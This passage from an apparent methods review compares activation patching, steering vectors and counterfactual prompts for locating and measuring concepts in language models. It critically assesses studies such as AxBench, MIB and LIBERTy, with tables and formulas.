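Because the module is optimised for the output, it may, like DAS, learn a pathway that the model does not normally use, so Im and colleagues treat its edits as a source of hypotheses. They estimated the contribution of each token's edit using gradients averaged over 16 steps between no edit and the full edit. They then compared these estimates with the actual effects of removing edits one at a time. The median rank correlation was 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in DeepSeek for ten edits per response (the five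 with the largest estimates and five random ones), and it was lower when they included every token.

The highest-scoring tokens were mostly words in the final question, such as "author" and "wrong", or layout and punctuation. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents scored in the top 5% of tokens in their response.

### Checking the tokens by patching

Im and colleagues then copied real activations from one prompt's run into the other's, without using the module. They patched the question, the filler tokens in the response, or both. The filler tokens were line breaks and indentation in Gemma, and line breaks and punctuation in DeepSeek.

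Patching the filler and question tokens together recovered 16.2% of the difference in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching only the filler recovered 11.4% in Gemma, and patching only the question recovered 11.3% in DeepSeek. Patching the chosen tokens recovered about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

This is good evidence that the module pointed to tokens that matter in the original model. The result also resembles what Tigges and colleagues found in film reviews, where commas carried part of the sentiment. But random tokens may be too easy a comparison. A change to the question can affect every prediction in the response, while a change near the end can affect only a few. Random tokens at similar positions would be a fairer control.

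The question also matters partly because it immediately follows the suggestion in the prompt. The patch could not include the suggestion itself, which is absent from the other prompt. Later layers can still attend directly to the suggestion's tokens, which may account for some of the 80% or more that patching did not recover.

Recovery measured by KL divergence can also be hard to interpret. Suppose a word has a probability of 10% on one prompt and 50% on the other, with the rest on a single alternative. An edit that raises it from 10% to 30%, halfway to 50%, recovers 83% of the divergence. A recovery of 16–19% corresponds to a rise from 10% to only 12% or 13%. Im and colleagues call the share carried by these tokens substantial, but in this example it would be a small shift.

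Much of that shift may be unrelated to the verdict. In one Gemma example, patching made the model more likely to say that it would "determine" rather than "choose" whether the author was in the wrong, and to attribute "guilt" rather than suspicion to the author. In another, the largest change was a 39-percentage-point rise in the probability of the word "original". An average over every token mixes these changes in wording with changes in judgement. Measuring the patch's effect on the final answer separately would show how much of the suggestion's influence on the verdict passes through these tokens.

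### Fixed answers, fixed directions and changing prompts

The three methods make long answers manageable by holding different things constant while they look for a location.

| Study | Held fixed | Changed | Output measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | The original prompt and two answers | One head's output, copied from the other prompt | Relative probability of the two answers |
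| Venhoff and colleagues | The labelled text and, at each layer, one direction | The layer where the direction is added | Estimated change in the next-word prediction |
| Im and colleagues | One response at a time | The prompt, then activations at chosen tokens | Difference between predictions at every token |

With the text fixed, any change in the predictions must come from the intervention, so small effects become measurable. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha also fixed the text when they patched between steered and unsteered refusals. The drawback of fixing the text is that the tokens the model would have generated can't affect its later predictions. If an edit makes a reasoning model write "Wait", that word may lead to another thousand tokens of reasoning, but a fixed text that continues with "So the answer is" shows only the edit's effect on the probability of "Wait". Im and colleagues reduce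 this problem by using responses written under both prompts, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues score two answers, but the model might write many others.

A fixed direction is useful when no matching prompt exists, as with backtracking, but someone must first name the behaviour and label examples of it. The result then depends on whether one vector captures the behaviour in every setting. Im and colleagues don't need labels, because the contrast between the prompts defines what they are looking for. However, their map shows only which tokens carry the suggestion's influence, not whether those tokens encode the user's opinion, a harsher view of the author or just a different choice of words.

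## Edited activations and counterfactual prompts compared

Copying an activation from a counterfactual prompt transfers every difference between the two prompts that reaches the patched component. Editing an activation along a direction changes only its projection on that direction, but the researcher has to choose the direction and how far to move along it.

| | Copying from a counterfactual prompt | Editing along a direction |
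|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The original prompt and every component that doesn't depend on the patched one | The same, plus the part of the activation perpendicular to the direction |
| What it needs | A second prompt with the same structure that differs in little but the concept | A direction, usually from texts with and without the concept, and a target value or strength |
| What it costs | Writing and checking pairs, then one run per component or a gradient estimate | Labelling texts, searching over layers and strengths, then the same runs or estimates |
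| How it can mislead | Differences in wording look like the concept, and components that behave alike on both prompts show no effect | The direction may track something else or act through an unused pathway, and a large step may take the activation off-distribution |

Editing activations saves the work of writing prompt pairs, but it doesn't reduce the number of model runs. Directional patching combines the two methods, because it needs a direction and a donor prompt.

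The seven cases illustrate these trade-offs. In BERT, reversing a clause feature required no rewritten sentences, but erasing features with INLP often removed much more than grammar. With film reviews, directional patching worked between phrases with almost no words in common. In the names task, patching a learned direction in an MLP weakened the model's preference for the right name, but patching the whole MLP did not. Swapping one instruction revealed which layers determine whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory, and a single number could then replace the instruction. Comparing steered and unsteered runs on the same text removed the need to match harmful requests with harmless ones. For antonyms, most of the heads that best represented the relation did not drive the answer. Changing one word turns a request for prose into one for verse, but no such change removes backtracking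 from a solution, so researchers labelled passages instead.

### Steering and the correct prompt's own activation

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether a steering vector recreates the activation that the right prompt would have produced. It uses function vectors, which are built from the average outputs of a few attention heads on prompts with worked examples.

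Qwen2.5-7B was tested on putting verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B on translating English into Spanish. Each test word had two prompts with the same ten examples and the same final question. The correct prompt pairs each example with its own answer, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". The shuffled prompt swaps the answers among the examples, so "dog" might be paired with "gato". Each model was run on 64 new prompts after a layer and a strength at which steering worked well had been chosen for it.

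All the interventions change the last token of the shuffled prompt:

- copying the correct prompt's activation after the chosen layer only;
- copying it after the chosen layer and every later one;
- adding the function vector at full strength;
- adding the function vector after shrinking it to the distance between the correct and shuffled activations;
- adding other directions after stretching them to the function vector's length.

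The gain from an intervention $c$ is how much it raises the log-probability of the right answer relative to an alternative answer. Shih and colleagues report it as a share of the gain from copying at every remaining layer:

$$E(c)=\frac{\text{average gain from } c}{\text{average gain from copying at every remaining layer}} .$$

| Intervention | Size | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
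| Correct prompt's activation, one layer | Natural | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector | Natural | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector | Full | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Correct minus shuffled activation, same prompt | Full | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Correct minus shuffled activation, average over other prompts | Full | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | Full | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction | Full | 0.175 | −0.316 |

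At natural size, neither the correct prompt's activation nor the function vector had much effect. The full function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Among directions of that length, it was the only one that clearly worked in Llama, while three others worked about as well in Qwen.

Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without reproducing the natural activation at the steered layer. They do not determine why the one-layer copy failed, but mention that the model may represent the task at other tokens or in later layers.

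How the function vectors were built supports the idea that the relevant signal comes later. Qwen's vector combines the outputs of heads in layers 16 to 18 but was added after layer 7. Llama's comes from a head in layer 13 and was added after layer 8. On the correct prompt, the activation is copied before those heads run, so it can't contain their output. When the heads run on the shuffled prompt, they still read the shuffled examples, because the copy changes only the last token. The one-layer copy would therefore probably fail even if the function vector closely resembled a signal that the model normally uses later.

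In another experiment that fits this explanation, they added function vectors at the usual layer and subtracted them at a later one. The task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. The vector may stay in the residual stream until late layers use it. Repeating the comparison just after the heads that supply the vector would show whether natural-sized changes work there.

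The factors of 77 and 26 also depend on the chosen strengths. Shih and colleagues multiplied the vectors by 15 in Qwen and 10 in Llama. Without this scaling, the vectors would be about 5 and 2.6 times as long as the natural change.

Copying at every remaining layer includes the last layer, so the model necessarily predicts the same first answer token as it does on the correct prompt. This makes the condition a reasonable unit of measurement, but its success is not evidence that copying at the earlier layers contributes anything. The score also compares the right answer with an alternative from the same set of answers, so for "walk" the choice could be between "walked" and the past tense of another verb. A vector could then score well in Qwen by increasing the model's attention to "walk", without carrying any information about tense, which might explain why so many directions worked.

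Steering can succeed at layers well before the one where the model normally produces the signal, so the best steering layer is poor evidence of where a concept first appears.

### An edit that the model computes with

The same paper describes an edit of natural size that did work. Shih and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves between eight states and to write down the state after each move. Each state includes one bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers left the written text alone and flipped this bit in the activation at layer 12:

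$$h' = h + \Pi_U\big(\mu(\tilde s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the average activation for the actual state, $\mu(\tilde s)$ the average for the state with the bit flipped, and $\Pi_U$ a projection onto 16 directions. The averages determine the size of the edit, so there is no strength to tune.

If the model uses the edited bit, it should apply the next move to the new state. It did so in 80% of tests under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% after random edits in the same number of dimensions. When the edit stayed the same but the next move changed, the result changed accordingly, which could not happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards a particular answer. Like the same-answer control for attention heads, this test distinguishes a computation from its result.

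On this task, a function vector produced the intended next state in 64% of held-out tests under the first set of rules, not far below the direct edit's 80%. However, the two changes to the activation had a median cosine similarity of only 0.25, and at most 13% of the function vector's squared length lay within the 16 directions. Similar success rates don't imply that two edits change the same thing.

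The model in this experiment had learned to write the state into its text and read it back. Other models may not store a state so neatly, and concepts such as sentiment usually have no rule that predicts exactly what an edit should do.

### Pushing one direction or copying the whole state

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) studied questions in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe on the models' activations recovered the answer the evidence supports at least about 97% of the time, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35–53% of the time.

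To test whether they could correct the answers, Ding and Zhang estimated a direction in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from prompts that ask whether one thing causes another and prompts that ask the reverse. They then set the projection on this direction to its average on questions that agree with common sense. Accuracy on 80 questions went from 50.0% to 51.2%. Setting the projection two standard deviations above that average gave 48.7%, and edits along two comparison directions gave 50.0% and 51.2%.

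Accuracy is a poor measure here. The right answer was "yes" to 47.5% of the questions, so an edit that pushed every answer the same way would help on about as many questions as it hurt. The share of "yes" answers is a better measure, but it rose only from 67.5% to 68.8%, or to 71.3% with the larger push. Ding and Zhang are therefore probably right that this one direction gives little control over the answer, though they caution that 80 questions are too few to rule out a small effect.

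They next took 42 questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation at the last token of layer 27. In the main test, the replacement activations came from commonsense questions the model had answered correctly, nearly all matched for the type of causal structure.

| Activation at the last token | Correct answers out of 42 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own activation | 0 | 0.000 |
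| Its own activation plus the average difference from the donors | 8 | 0.190 |
| A random other question's activation | 13 | 0.310 |
| A matched donor's activation | 24 | 0.571 |

Ding and Zhang interpret the last result as evidence that the full state carries enough information to correct more than half the answers. But layer 27 is the model's last layer, followed only by the final normalisation and the output matrix, so replacing the whole activation makes the model give the donor's answer. Since the model had answered all the donor questions correctly, a patched answer should be correct exactly when both questions have the same right answer. The 0.571 then measures how often the paired questions had matching answers, not whether information about causes transferred between them.

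The ablation result has a similar weakness. Removing the direction at layer 27 eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's predictions on a question and its reversed version, while removing a random direction eliminated almost none. But by construction, the direction is the main difference between those prompts' activations, and removing it just before the output is likely to make the predictions more alike. Copying at a middle layer, with donors chosen to have the opposite answer, would test both claims better.

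Changing the question had a much larger effect than pushing activations along the direction. In a further test, Qwen-7B was right only 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% of the time when choosing between two arrows labelled A and B. The correct arrow was always A, so a preference for that letter may have inflated the score. That preference can't fully explain the result, because the model scored below 40% on another version where the right answer was also always A.

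### Measuring an effect

An edit that controls the output may still be a poor measure of a concept's effect. If each unit of a steering vector adds $a$ to the logit difference, then $m$ units add $am$, and a researcher can get almost any effect by choosing $m$. The result measures the concept's effect only if the researcher chooses $m$ based on something other than the desired output, such as the difference between average projections with and without the concept. In the belief model described earlier, the steering strength likewise determines how many examples the vector replaces.

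*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for methods that estimate a concept's effect on a model's decision. Each text has a known counterfactual because the researchers wrote the rules that generate both versions.

1. Specify how each concept depends on the others and on random noise. In job applications, for example, gender can affect education and work experience.
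2. Draw a value for every concept, choose a fictional author and a template, and have GPT-4o write the text without any randomness in its choice of words.
3. Change one concept, keep the noise, the author and the template, and recalculate every concept that depends on the changed one.
4. Have GPT-4o write the text again from the new values.

The reference effect is the change in the tested model's class probabilities,

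$$f(x')-f(x),$$

where $x$ is the original text and $x'$ its counterfactual.

The effect measured with counterfactual prompts includes indirect effects. Changing an applicant's gender may also change the education described in the application, and the model then responds to both changes. Editing an activation along a gender direction leaves most of the model's information about education in place, so it estimates something closer to a direct effect. The two estimates can therefore differ even if both methods work perfectly.

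Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on texts about workplace violence, diseases and job applications. They ran the erasure method LEACE only on the disease texts, where removing a symptom has a clear meaning. The table therefore covers only that dataset.

| Method | Error (0 is best) | Agreement on order (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by the activations of a fine-tuned model | 0.36 | 0.75 |
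| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Matching finds an existing text that resembles the original but has a different value for the concept. The last column measures how often a method and the reference agree on which of two changes raises the probability of a class more. Guessing would give about 0.5, so neither LEACE nor the generated counterfactuals ranked the effects usefully. The rows are not perfectly comparable because LEACE requires access to activations, so its average omits GPT-4o, one of the five models included in the other averages.

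LEACE may also measure something other than the effect of removing the symptom, because it moves every text to the same average value of the concept. Suppose that half the texts mention dizziness, and that the average projection is 2 with dizziness and 0 without it. Erasure then moves a text that mentions dizziness from 2 to 1, only half the distance to a text without it. Setting the projection to 0 would come closer to the reference, but none of the eight methods does this. The results are therefore evidence against using erasure to measure effects, but not against edited activations in general.

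The poor result for generated counterfactuals is surprising because they did better than matching on CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews. People wrote the reference counterfactuals in CEBaB by editing the reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models imitate such edits well, while LIBERTy requires a text that follows from its rules. The ranking of methods thus depends on what counts as the right counterfactual. Since both the rules and the texts in LIBERTy are artificial, it is too early to conclude that matching is generally better.

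### Controlling the output

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods detect a concept and how well they make a model express it. The tests covered 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and two layers in each of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Most of the methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept.

For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept on half the instructions and tested it on the other half. The prompting baseline added a prompt about the concept, written by a language model, before the instruction.

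| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Steering vector trained only to produce the text | 0.912 | 0.026 |

Prompting clearly steered the output best, and its advantage was larger in the bigger model. ReFT-r1 came close in one layer of the 2-billion-parameter model. Difference in means detected concepts slightly better than prompting but steered much worse. The linear probe detected them almost as well as difference in means and steered even worse, in line with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best direction for detection is often not the best for steering.

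The detection test is fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914, so a direction could do well by tracking vocabulary. The 500 concepts came from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues say these often concern individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. When they selected autoencoder features using the labelled examples, detection rose to 0.917 but steering fell slightly, to 0.157.

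These results provide little evidence about localisation. A prompt can affect activations throughout the model, so its success doesn't show which components carry the concept. The low steering scores also don't set an upper limit on what edits can achieve, because AxBench adds one vector to the residual stream at a layer chosen in advance. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues later had much more success steering selected heads towards verse, but they also knew much more in advance about which heads to edit.

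### A benchmark for localisation

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests localisation directly. It covers the names task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. One track tests locating the components and connections that produce a behaviour, and the other tests locating the part of an activation that carries a particular variable.

In the first track, a method ranks the connections between components. Mueller and colleagues keep the top fraction $k$ as a circuit $C_k$, and replace the activations that pass along all other connections with those from a counterfactual prompt. They then measure

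$$f(C_k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ the intact model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything replaced. A circuit that behaves like the full model scores 1. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they add up the distance from 1 over all sizes:

$$\mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk ,$$

which they approximate from ten sizes. Zero is the best score.

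The choice of counterfactual prompt largely determines what the circuit explains. In the names task, replacing a name with a random one tests how the model chooses the correct name over a random name, not how it produces the name at all. In a multiple-choice question, changing the order of the answers tests something different from changing their letter labels. MIB therefore fixes the counterfactual prompt for every example, so that methods can't score differently just because they used different prompt pairs.

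On the names task in GPT-2 small, where lower scores are better, attribution patching scored 0.03 with counterfactual prompts and 0.29 with average activations, while random circuits scored 0.75. Counterfactual prompts also worked better than averages on the other tasks and models. But the benchmark evaluates circuits with counterfactual prompts, which favors methods that use them to find circuits, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. In a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, attribution patching identified the right connections slightly better with average activations than with counterfactual prompts, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect. This is only one artificial model, but the result suggests that the gap on the other tasks partly reflects how the benchmark scores circuits.

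Information flow routes, a method that uses no interventions, selects connections where one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. On the names task, it did better than random circuits in GPT-2 but slightly worse than them in Gemma and Llama. Similarity was an unreliable guide to causal effect, as with the attention heads that represented antonyms without causing the answer.

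In the second track, a researcher might, for example, copy the supposed carry features from "30 + 47" into "17 + 25". The model has to carry a one in "17 + 25" because the units add up to 12, but it carries nothing in "30 + 47". If those features do represent the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such predictions that are correct.

Mueller and colleagues compared directions learned with DAS to sparse autoencoder features and to individual entries of the activation, which they call neurons. A trained mask selects the useful features or neurons, so all three methods use the expected answers during training. The table gives averages over layers. The multiple-choice questions cover easy school science.

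| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer | Gemma-2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 |
| Position of the right answer | Llama-3.1 8B | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Letter of the right answer | Gemma-2 2B | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Letter of the right answer | Llama-3.1 8B | 88 | 85 | 74 |
| Carry in addition | Gemma-2 2B | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Carry in addition | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 |

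DAS did best in five of the six rows, and autoencoder features did no better than neurons in any of them. The advantage of DAS is smaller in each method's best layer. For the answer letter in Gemma, neurons reached 99% and DAS 94%. DAS also trains on the quantity that the benchmark measures. A high score therefore shows that its directions control the variable, but they could still do so through the kind of artificial pathway that Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP. That specific problem is less likely here because these tests edit the residual stream.

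None of the methods worked well for the carry in Gemma. Either the methods missed features that are hard to find, or the model doesn't add by carrying a one, and the score can't show which.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to improve on these results, with ten methods from four teams. One team averaged the importance scores that several circuit-finding methods gave to each connection. On a second measure, which is higher when a circuit more strongly favors the right answer, this method scored 2.43 on the names task in GPT-2, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for the best single gradient method. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can leave out components that reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

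Other gains were less consistent. One team removed connections whose effect changed sign when they resampled the training data. This method's CMD scores were close to the best on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama it scored 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching of connections. On the names task, a method that ranks whole paths through the model scored 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen. Several scores on the names task in GPT-2 are now so close to zero that they can no longer separate the better methods.

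In the second track, one team achieved large improvements with nonlinear transformations of the activations. This may mean that some variables don't lie along fixed directions. But a more flexible transformation, trained on the effect of patching, can also more easily create an effect that the model doesn't normally use. Arad and colleagues report better scores on held-out examples, which shows that the transformations generalise but doesn't rule this out.

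### Which method for which question

Counterfactual prompts are better than edited activations for finding where a model first computes a concept. In the study of prompt and memory, swapping the instruction revealed layers that the later edit bypassed. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, steering worked when applied before the relevant heads had run, so a search for the best steering layer would have identified the wrong location.

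Edits are more useful than counterfactual prompts for tracing which later components respond to a known signal, especially when there is no natural second prompt, as with refusal and backtracking. The safest starting point is an edit no larger than the usual difference in activations between texts with and without the concept. If only a much larger edit works, the result is better evidence that the edit can control the model than of how the model normally behaves.

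Directional patching is the best way to check whether a component found with prompts carries the concept or just the wording. In the film-review circuit, comparing directional patching with ordinary patching showed that the heads carry information besides sentiment.

Measuring how much a concept affects a decision requires first deciding whether the concept's consequences should change with it. To measure the total effect of gender on the assessment of job applications, researchers need texts in which education and experience can change too. If they can't generate reliable counterfactuals, matching real applications is a reasonable choice. Editing activations along a gender direction suits the narrower question of how the model uses gender when the rest of the application stays the same, provided that the direction doesn't also encode education.

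A prompt is the obvious first choice for controlling what a model writes, because prompting did best in AxBench and requires no access to activations. An edit is worth trying when a prompt fails or when the aim is to learn which components respond, but producing the desired text does not prove that the edit changed the concept. The eight-state experiment tests whether the concept changed most clearly, because the researchers could change the next move and predict a different result from the same edit.
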